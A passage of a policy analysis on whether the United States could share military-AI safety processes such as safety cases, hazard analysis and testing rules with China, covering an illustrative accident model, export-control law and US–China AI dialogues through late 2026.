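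The problem is wider than military aircraft. Tim Kelly of the University of York described seven traps for people who write safety cases, and two of them would tempt anyone who receives a safety process from abroad. Some organisations treat the document as the goal and write it without working out what makes the system safe. In others, engineers learn to assemble a safety case but nobody learns to challenge one. After the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London, a former railway inspector told the public inquiry that auditors tended to check paperwork instead of what happened on the ground. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* describes a butcher whose food hazard plan included physically impossible claims about how fast his meat cooled. Inspectors missed them, and an outbreak of disease followed.

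These examples come mostly from inquiries into disasters, where investigators are likely to find bad paperwork. Investigators rarely examine a safety case that led an engineer to move a hot pipe, because no accident followed. A navy can learn from such inquiries how paperwork misleads people, but little about how often it does.

Haddon-Cave wanted Britain to keep safety cases, which he calls invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended shorter ones, written inside the armed services with help from crews and mechanics. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that their writers would try to control risks instead of proving that the system was safe. The government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations, according to UK Judiciary's *Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, the text of another speech. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, still uses safety cases, and its guide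 for inspectors includes the Nimrod shortcomings as an appendix.

His reply is fair to the method, since a careless safety case does not prove that careful ones fail. But it is less useful to a state that wants to know what will happen if it sends the method to a rival. If every failure counts as improper use, no accident could ever be evidence against the process. The state needs to know how an ordinary organisation uses the process without its inventors supervising, which is roughly what Urbach and colleagues measured in Ontario.

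### An illustrative model of accident reduction

A simple model can separate the effect of a process from the effect of the technique behind it. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented:

accident reduction = k × m × f

Here k is the share of accident risk that comes from hazards the recipient can recognise, m is the added share of those hazards that it acts on because of the process, and f is how well its fixes work, from 0 for useless to 1 for perfect. Suppose a navy can recognise hazards that make up 60% of its risk, the process leads it to act on an additional half of them, and its fixes remove 70% of the risk from those it acts on. Its accident risk then falls by 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 21%.

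A process alone mainly raises m, because it gives someone the duty to look, a deadline and the power to stop a release. Technique raises k, because engineers learn what failures look like, and f, because they learn better remedies.

| Recipient | k | m | f | Fall in accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the process alone | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 21% |
| Receives the process and the technique | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | About 40% |
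| Receives the process alone and enforces it strictly | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 38% |
| Receives both and enforces the process strictly | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 73% |
| Receives the process alone and only fills in the forms | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 2% |
| Receives both and only fills in the forms | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 4% |

With these numbers, strictly enforcing a process without the technique achieves nearly as much as sharing the technique. But the state sharing the process cannot make a foreign admiral enforce a rule, while it can choose to share the technique. Because the factors multiply, a very low value for any one of them makes the product very low. For Hazard H73, for example, the Nimrod's engineers had the knowledge, but m was close to zero.

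The surgical results fit the same pattern. Operating teams everywhere can recognise most of the mistakes on the checklist and know how to correct them, so k and f should not differ much between the 2009 hospitals and Ontario. If they don't, m must have been many times higher in 2009. The model does not show whether Ontario's m was low because teams ignored the list or because they were already doing what it asked. The difference matters for a rival like China, whose engineers already have hazard-tracking standards. If they apply those standards conscientiously to AI, a foreign process might add only a tenth to what they act on, and accidents would fall by about 4%.

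The model leaves out the harm false confidence can do. In the 21% case, hazards the navy cannot recognise make up the other 40% of its risk. Suppose a signed safety case makes crews less watchful, and this raises the risk from those hazards by half. Total risk then rises by 20 percentage points, cancelling almost the whole gain. When k is 0.9, the same complacency adds only five points.

The model also leaves out the possibility that a navy will use automatic mode more once it is safer, an effect RAND compared to seatbelts letting a driver go faster. If accidents per hour in automatic mode fall by 21%, a navy that spends 27% more hours in that mode has as many accidents as before. With shared technique, it would have to increase its use by about 68% to cancel the benefit.

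### Which AI failures discipline can catch

A careful clerk would notice some failures of military AI, but only a skilled tester would notice others. The table sorts some failures of the warship's classifier by what it takes to detect them.

| Failure | What detects it | Is a written process enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The crew installs version 4.4, but testers approved 4.3 | Comparing two version numbers before sailing | Yes |
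| The ship takes a classifier approved for the Baltic into another sea | Comparing the approval with the ship's orders | Yes, if the approval names places or conditions that a crew can observe |
| Two officers each think the other may switch off automatic mode | Asking who has the authority | Yes |
| A catastrophic hazard is still open when an official signs | Counting the open entries | Yes |
| The classifier depends too heavily on transponder replies | Replaying recordings with the replies deleted | No |
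| Air traffic slowly stops resembling the training data | Statistical comparison of recent inputs with the training data | The duty to compare, yes; the comparison, no |
| Somebody has tampered with the training data | Searching the data and probing the model for odd behaviour | Only partly, through rules on who may change the data |
| The officer approves launches out of habit | Exercises with deliberately planted wrong labels | Only if someone can design convincing exercises |

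The top four failures resemble H73. The people involved have the facts they need, but nobody is required to put them together or has the power to stop the ship. A rival could catch these failures with rules alone, and those rules would reveal almost nothing about the sender's weapons. In the other cases, nobody has the facts until someone runs a test. A rule can require a navy to check for tampered training data without specifying what signs to look for, and a team that searches badly may certify the data as clean.

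Hazard analysis falls between process and technique. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed one widely used method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It treats an accident as a failure to control a system, even when no component breaks, so engineers using it examine how the parts work together. STPA is a technique by the definitions used here, because engineers use it to find failures. But it is published and general, so a state could recommend it to a rival without describing a weapon.

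*RL-STPA* (2026), a paper on machine-learning systems that learn by trial and error, sets out its five steps. For the warship they might go as follows:

1. Define the losses to prevent, here the shooting down of an airliner, and the limits of the system under study.
2. Draw who or what controls what. The classifier labels a track, the software starts a launch, the infrared camera confirms the target and the officer can veto.
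3. List the control actions that could be unsafe, such as a launch against a civil aircraft or a veto that comes too late.
4. Work out why each could happen. The label may be wrong, the software may treat a missing camera picture as confirmation, or the officer may see nothing except the label.
5. Turn the answers into requirements, for example that a missing picture must block the launch.

None of these steps requires anyone to look inside the classifier. An engineer with a diagram of the ship's systems and enough patience could have found the missing-picture fault, which lay in the ordinary software around the model. STPA helps less with the classifier itself. The fourth step leads analysts to suspect that airliners climbing from coastal airports were rare in the training data, but somebody still has to test whether they are right and how often the error occurs.

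Weapons that learn their whole behaviour are harder to analyse. *RL-STPA* explains that the steps map clearly onto the engineered parts of traditional systems, but analysts have to reinterpret them when a trained neural network is in control. If an autonomous boat has learned in a simulator to avoid collisions and an analyst notices it making a dangerous turn, the software has no rule to correct. The analyst must find out which situations cause the turn, and perhaps how the training rewarded it, and then change the training. A navy without experience in training such systems could follow all five steps and still not know what to fix.

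Evidence that the method prevents failures is promising but slight. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that developers of the most capable general-purpose models cannot be highly confident of having found every significant risk without a systematic method. It cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. Earlier knowledge of the defects they found would probably have let Google avoid at least four major incidents. But this estimate was made after the fact and covers one company's service. Google also had engineers who could understand and fix the defects, and a navy that receives the same method may not have such engineers.

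The value of a shared process therefore depends on how much of a rival's risk comes from lapses of discipline. The model can give a rough range. Suppose that a navy recognises and fixes such lapses well (k and f both 0.9) but technical failures poorly (k of 0.2 and f of 0.4), and that the process gets it to act on an additional half of the problems it recognises in each group.

| Share of accident risk from lapses of discipline | Fall in accidents from the process alone |
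|---|---|
| 80% | 33% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 20% | 11% |

The share of incidents caused by lapses in following the rules will probably fall over time in a navy that enforces them, because enforcement removes the lapses first and leaves the technical failures. A navy could estimate its own share by checking each incident report for whether someone who followed the existing rules would have caught the fault. It could publish that percentage without describing any incident, though a high figure would embarrass its officers and a low one would show a rival that the weapons themselves were at fault.

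## Motives, legal limits and channels for an exchange

States may refuse to exchange even safety processes because doing so could expose weaknesses. They may also fear spying, doubt that anyone will follow the rules in wartime, and know that they cannot check whether a rival follows them at all.

### Spying and embarrassment

Past exchanges gave both sides grounds for suspicion. Americans brought rock samples home from China's nuclear test site, and Pakistani officials feared a hidden switch inside American equipment. A process is easier to trust than a device because the receiver can read all of it. If an American template requires a crew to compare the classifier's version number with the approved one before sailing, Chinese officers can see everything the rule does.

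A rival state might question why the United States is sharing a safety process. A rule that an officer must confirm every launch slows a warship's response to real missiles, and in a war with the United States those missiles would be American. The rival can protect itself by adopting rules selectively, for instance by requiring confirmation only near air routes in peacetime.

Meetings are riskier for the sender than sharing the template. An American reviewer who answers questions for two days will probably reveal more than the template does, because the answers draw on cases the reviewer remembers. The Americans also learn about Chinese weapons from the questions, so both countries' security services have a reason to object.

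Asking a rival for help is embarrassing and risky. A navy that asks how to stop a classifier from labelling airliners as hostile reveals that its classifier does this. Reading a published document does not reveal such flaws, and a government can reissue foreign rules as a national standard, as China did with American environmental tests. Sharing can also embarrass the sender, because a list of lessons learned shows lawmakers and allies its past mistakes.

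### Rules in wartime

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warns in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless clear limits reserve some decisions for people. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) He adds that the Chinese armed forces want AI partly to act faster than their adversaries. A slow review process works against that aim.

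Suppose a navy's only review team needs 30 days to fully review a new classifier, and engineers produce twelve new versions during a 120-day war because the enemy keeps changing its missiles. The team can fully review only four of them. If the rules require a full review every time, commanders must either fight with old software or break the rules to use the other eight versions. A rule written in peacetime could instead require a two-day check of all twelve versions (24 days) and a full review of the three that change most (90 days), which the team could finish in 114 days.

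A state could safely advise a rival to prepare a short minimum check for wartime, which might cover version numbers, unresolved catastrophic hazards and a replay of civil air traffic. Sharing its own check would be less wise, because an enemy would learn which faults are most likely to go undetected.

### Advice that nobody can check

A foreign government cannot see whether an admiral reads the hazard log before signing it. Sharing advice needs much less verification than a bargain does, because the sender gives up less. If the United States publishes a template and China ignores it, the United States has lost almost nothing. If the United States keeps its ships out of automatic mode near air routes in return for a Chinese promise to do the same, and China breaks that promise, American ships lose reaction time in a fight.

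The benefit of free advice may also be small. Suppose that a rival's military AI has a 1% chance each year of setting off a crisis, that a good process would cut this by a fifth, and that the rival has a 5% chance of adopting it properly. Publishing the process then lowers the yearly chance of a crisis by 0.01 percentage points. That is enough to justify posting a document, but not giving away a useful technique. The gain could disappear if, as RAND warns, safer weapons reach the fleet sooner.

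Publishing safety processes avoids several of these difficulties because nobody has to trust a visitor, ask for help or promise anything. John McNaughton's 1962 speech about nuclear locks is an example. But readers cannot ask questions, and they may not believe that the danger applies to their own country.

### Published material under American export rules

American law also favours publication. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) govern exports of weapons and related data and services. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations govern exports of dual-use goods and technology, which have both civil and military uses.

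The Commerce Department's export rules don't cover unclassified technology and software that the public can obtain and pass on without restriction, apart from some encryption software. Posting material on an open website is enough to qualify. The ITAR don't cover information in the public domain, which includes material in bookshops, public libraries and patents, presentations at open conferences in the United States, and anything the responsible government agency has approved for unlimited release. The Pentagon gave that approval to MIL-STD-882E and to its guidebook on testing AI, so a Chinese engineer may read both.

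The ITAR also exclude general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities, such as the calculation that gives 299 clean trials. Even an unpublished blank hazard log or safety case probably falls outside the rules, because nobody needs it to build or operate a particular weapon. But a company cannot free its own weapon data from the rules just by publishing them, because the State Department has long maintained that the company needs official approval first.

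### When advice becomes a defence service

Advice can require a licence even if every document behind it is public. The ITAR define a "defense service" to include helping foreign persons to design, build, test, repair or use a weapon on the American munitions list. The definition also covers training foreign forces and giving them military advice, and it has no general exception for help that draws only on public information. The State Department has proposed several rewrites since 2011, including one in July 2024 that focused on help to foreign militaries and intelligence services. Workshop organisers would therefore need to check the wording in force at the time.

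For the warship, the law distinguishes between sharing a general rule and applying it. An American engineer may point Chinese naval officers to the published formula for the number of trials. But an engineer who reads their test plan and tells them it includes too few coastal departures is helping a foreign force to test a weapon. That needs a licence, and American policy is to refuse arms licences for China. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

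An accident investigation in 1996 shows that such advice can require a licence even when it has little technical content. In February of that year, a Chinese Long March rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed seconds after launch. Insurers wanted outsiders to check the Chinese explanation, so the satellite's maker, Space Systems/Loral, led a review committee that included engineers from Hughes, another satellite company. The committee gave its findings to the Chinese side without a State Department licence.

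According to the Cox committee, Chinese investigators had blamed one part of the rocket's guidance unit, and the reviewers pointed out that the fault might lie in another. Further Chinese tests found it there. Loral agreed in 2002 to pay $20 million to settle the government's charges. In 2003, Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to pay $32 million over this failure and an earlier one.

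In their most valuable remark, the reviewers in effect asked whether the investigators had ruled out another cause. Any independent review board is supposed to ask this, and the duty to ask it is purely a matter of process. But the reviewers knew which cause to ask about, and their knowledge helped China fix a rocket closely related to its missiles. A reviewer who asked a rival navy whether it had tested its classifier with the transponder replies deleted would be giving much the same kind of help.

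### Limits on contact with the Chinese military

Congress reacted to the espionage scandal of 1999 with a further restriction. Section 1201 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2000 forbids the defense secretary to authorise contacts with the Chinese military that would create a national security risk through "inappropriate exposure" to any of twelve subjects. These include:

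- nuclear operations;
- surveillance and reconnaissance;
- joint warfighting experiments and other work related to a transformation in warfare;
- military-related technology transfers;
- access to a Defense Department laboratory;
- "other advanced capabilities" of the armed forces.

Military AI could fall under several of these headings, but the law bars a contact only if the exposure is inappropriate and creates a risk. It also exempts search-and-rescue and humanitarian operations and exercises. The secretary therefore has considerable discretion. The Pentagon let Chinese ships join RIMPAC, a large naval exercise off Hawaii, in 2014 and 2016 while this law was in force. In 2018, Congress passed a separate law barring China from the exercise unless it met conditions such as ending land reclamation in the South China Sea.

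Section 1201 would seem to allow a discussion of blank incident forms but not a visit to watch a classifier fail its tests. A cautious official might refuse both, since lawmakers are more likely to punish an official for a leak than to reward one for preventing an accident.

| Activity | American arms rules | Section 1201, if Chinese officers take part |
|---|---|---|
| Posting an approved template online | Uncontrolled | No contact, so it does not apply |
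| Presenting published rules at an open conference | Normally uncontrolled | Low risk |
| Closed workshop on blank forms and who may stop a release | Probably uncontrolled until somebody discusses a real weapon | The secretary must judge the exposure |
| Comments on the Chinese navy's own test plan | Defence service; licence normally refused | High risk, because the comments draw on American experience |
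| Visit to an American test range | Controlled if visitors learn technical data | Almost certainly barred |

American law makes the least useful help the easiest to give. The activities at the top of the table can be done on paper, while those at the bottom involve the experienced people whom Chinese airlines and nuclear regulators relied on.

Government officials can sometimes share controlled information without an arms licence, but Section 1201 would still limit the Pentagon. NASA, which runs America's aviation incident reporting system, is also restricted. Since 2011, annual spending laws have barred it from cooperating bilaterally with China unless it first certifies, among other things, that the work poses no risk of transferring sensitive technology. In China, a revised secrecy law that took effect in May 2024 extends protection to "work secrets", official information that is not classified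 but could cause harm if leaked, so a Chinese officer might need permission to share even a blank form.

### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

Most official work on military AI has avoided these restrictions by staying general. In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary commitments that it reissued that November. Endorsing states say they will review the legality of their systems, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train operators not to trust machines too readily, and test systems throughout their life cycles. They also promise to make data sources, design procedures and documentation auditable by their own defence personnel, though not by other states.

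By late 2024 nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not. The endorsers met in Maryland in March 2024 and formed working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight. Most endorsers are American allies and partners, which already have other ways to share testing methods. For a rival, the declaration is mainly a published list of American intentions.

The declaration first appeared at a summit in The Hague on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands organised with South Korea. The United States and China, the two states that matter most for this exchange, both endorsed the summit's call to action but withdrew their support as later documents became more specific. The 2024 summit in Seoul produced a more detailed "blueprint", which the United States supported and China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February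 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the final text, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

### Work at the United Nations

Both countries still take part in United Nations discussions of military AI. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain that asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views, and he published them in 2025. A second resolution called for informal talks in Geneva in 2026. The submissions are public, so any navy can read what another state has chosen to write, but they are statements of policy and contain no working procedures.

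A separate UN group has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 its members, who include the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that risk assessments and mitigation measures should be part of designing, developing, testing and deploying any weapon that uses emerging technology. All three states have therefore accepted in writing that they should do something like hazard analysis, but they have not agreed on who should do it or what record to keep.

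### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Experts meeting unofficially have gone into more detail. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Its first leaders were John Allen, a retired Marine general who headed Brookings at the time, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. They wrote in 2020 about putting certain targets and kinds of data off limits to AI-enabled weapons. In 2024 the two institutions published a glossary of AI terms.

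The experts who agreed on 22 testing practices that December came closer to a shared process. Neither group has reported whether any military changed a procedure as a result.

| Channel | American and Chinese participation | What it has exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration | United States only | Voluntary commitments on oversight, training and testing |
| REAIM summits | Both endorsed the 2023 text; neither signed in 2026 | General principles |
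| UN General Assembly | Both | Published statements of national views |
| UN group on autonomous weapons | Both | Guiding principles, including one on risk assessment |
| Brookings–Tsinghua | Experts from both | Terms and proposals for limits |
| Naval safety talks | Both | Accounts of real encounters between ships and aircraft |

Only the naval talks deal regularly with actual incidents. None of the others is publicly known to have been used to share a working hazard log, a test procedure or a report of an accident involving a military AI system.

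### The American and Chinese governments' AI dialogue

China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that China seemed to treat them as part of stabilising the wider relationship, while the American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, concludes that the two sides expected different conversations. It finds more common ground now, because Chinese institutions have begun to invest in safety. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has run its own tests for extreme risks, and a co-founder of the American company Anthropic described the results as similar to his company's.

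Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said its purpose was a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry announced on 24 September that the first session had taken place during trade talks in the United States. Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, led the session.

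After Xi's visit to Washington the same month, both governments formally announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ slightly. The White House described a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" whose next exchange would occur "by November 2026", and the Chinese government described an "AI Dialogue" that would meet "in November". Two days later a Chinese spokesperson told reporters that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

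Bessent gave more detail on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides would share testing methods and create a direct line for alerts about serious AI incidents. This proposal is the nearest official counterpart to an exchange of safety processes. Bessent spoke of testing advanced models before their release, which suggests commercial models rather than weapons. "Testing methods" could mean anything from a checklist to techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, which would be riskier to share.

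It is unclear whether the November meeting took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, gave the date as 27 November and stated that both governments had confirmed it. No known public report describes the meeting itself. The presidents had discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and either government could count that as the promised exchange. Trump announced afterwards that the two sides would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain or when they would be negotiated.

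According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government has publicly explained who will staff the incident channel or what should follow an alert. Even a working channel would serve a different purpose from the reporting systems that make aviation safer. If a Chinese warship shot down an airliner by mistake, a prompt call could persuade Washington that it was not an attack, but it would not help either navy find the same fault in another ship unless a later message explained the cause.

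### Whether the dialogue covers military systems

The two September texts neither mention nor exclude weapons. The strongest claim about military AI came from Bessent on 20 November. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

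The Chinese account is vaguer. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site volny.centrum.cz, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry named no specific limits on military systems. It also asks whether a person must approve each attack or only the whole operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

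A warship that fires on one radar track in automatic mode is probably not carrying out a "major military action", so the understanding might not apply to it. If it did, an officer with eight seconds to veto a launch might count as human involvement. Either navy could therefore shoot down an airliner without breaching Bessent's version of the agreement.

Another obstacle is that the officials in charge, a treasury secretary and a vice premier, can discuss commercial models but do not command navies or keep their incident reports. Linking the dialogue to trade also exposes it to disputes over chips. The American government tightened limits on remote access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China objected, although the meeting went ahead. Carnegie argues against loosening chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Such a deal would also replace voluntary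 advice with an exchange of commitments, which would again need verification.

Talks between the US and Chinese armed forces are a more natural place to discuss military accidents. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and the working group on maritime safety met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters. The two sides are also drafting a memorandum on accident prevention, but progress has been slow, partly because American officials disagree about it. No public description of the memorandum mentions AI.
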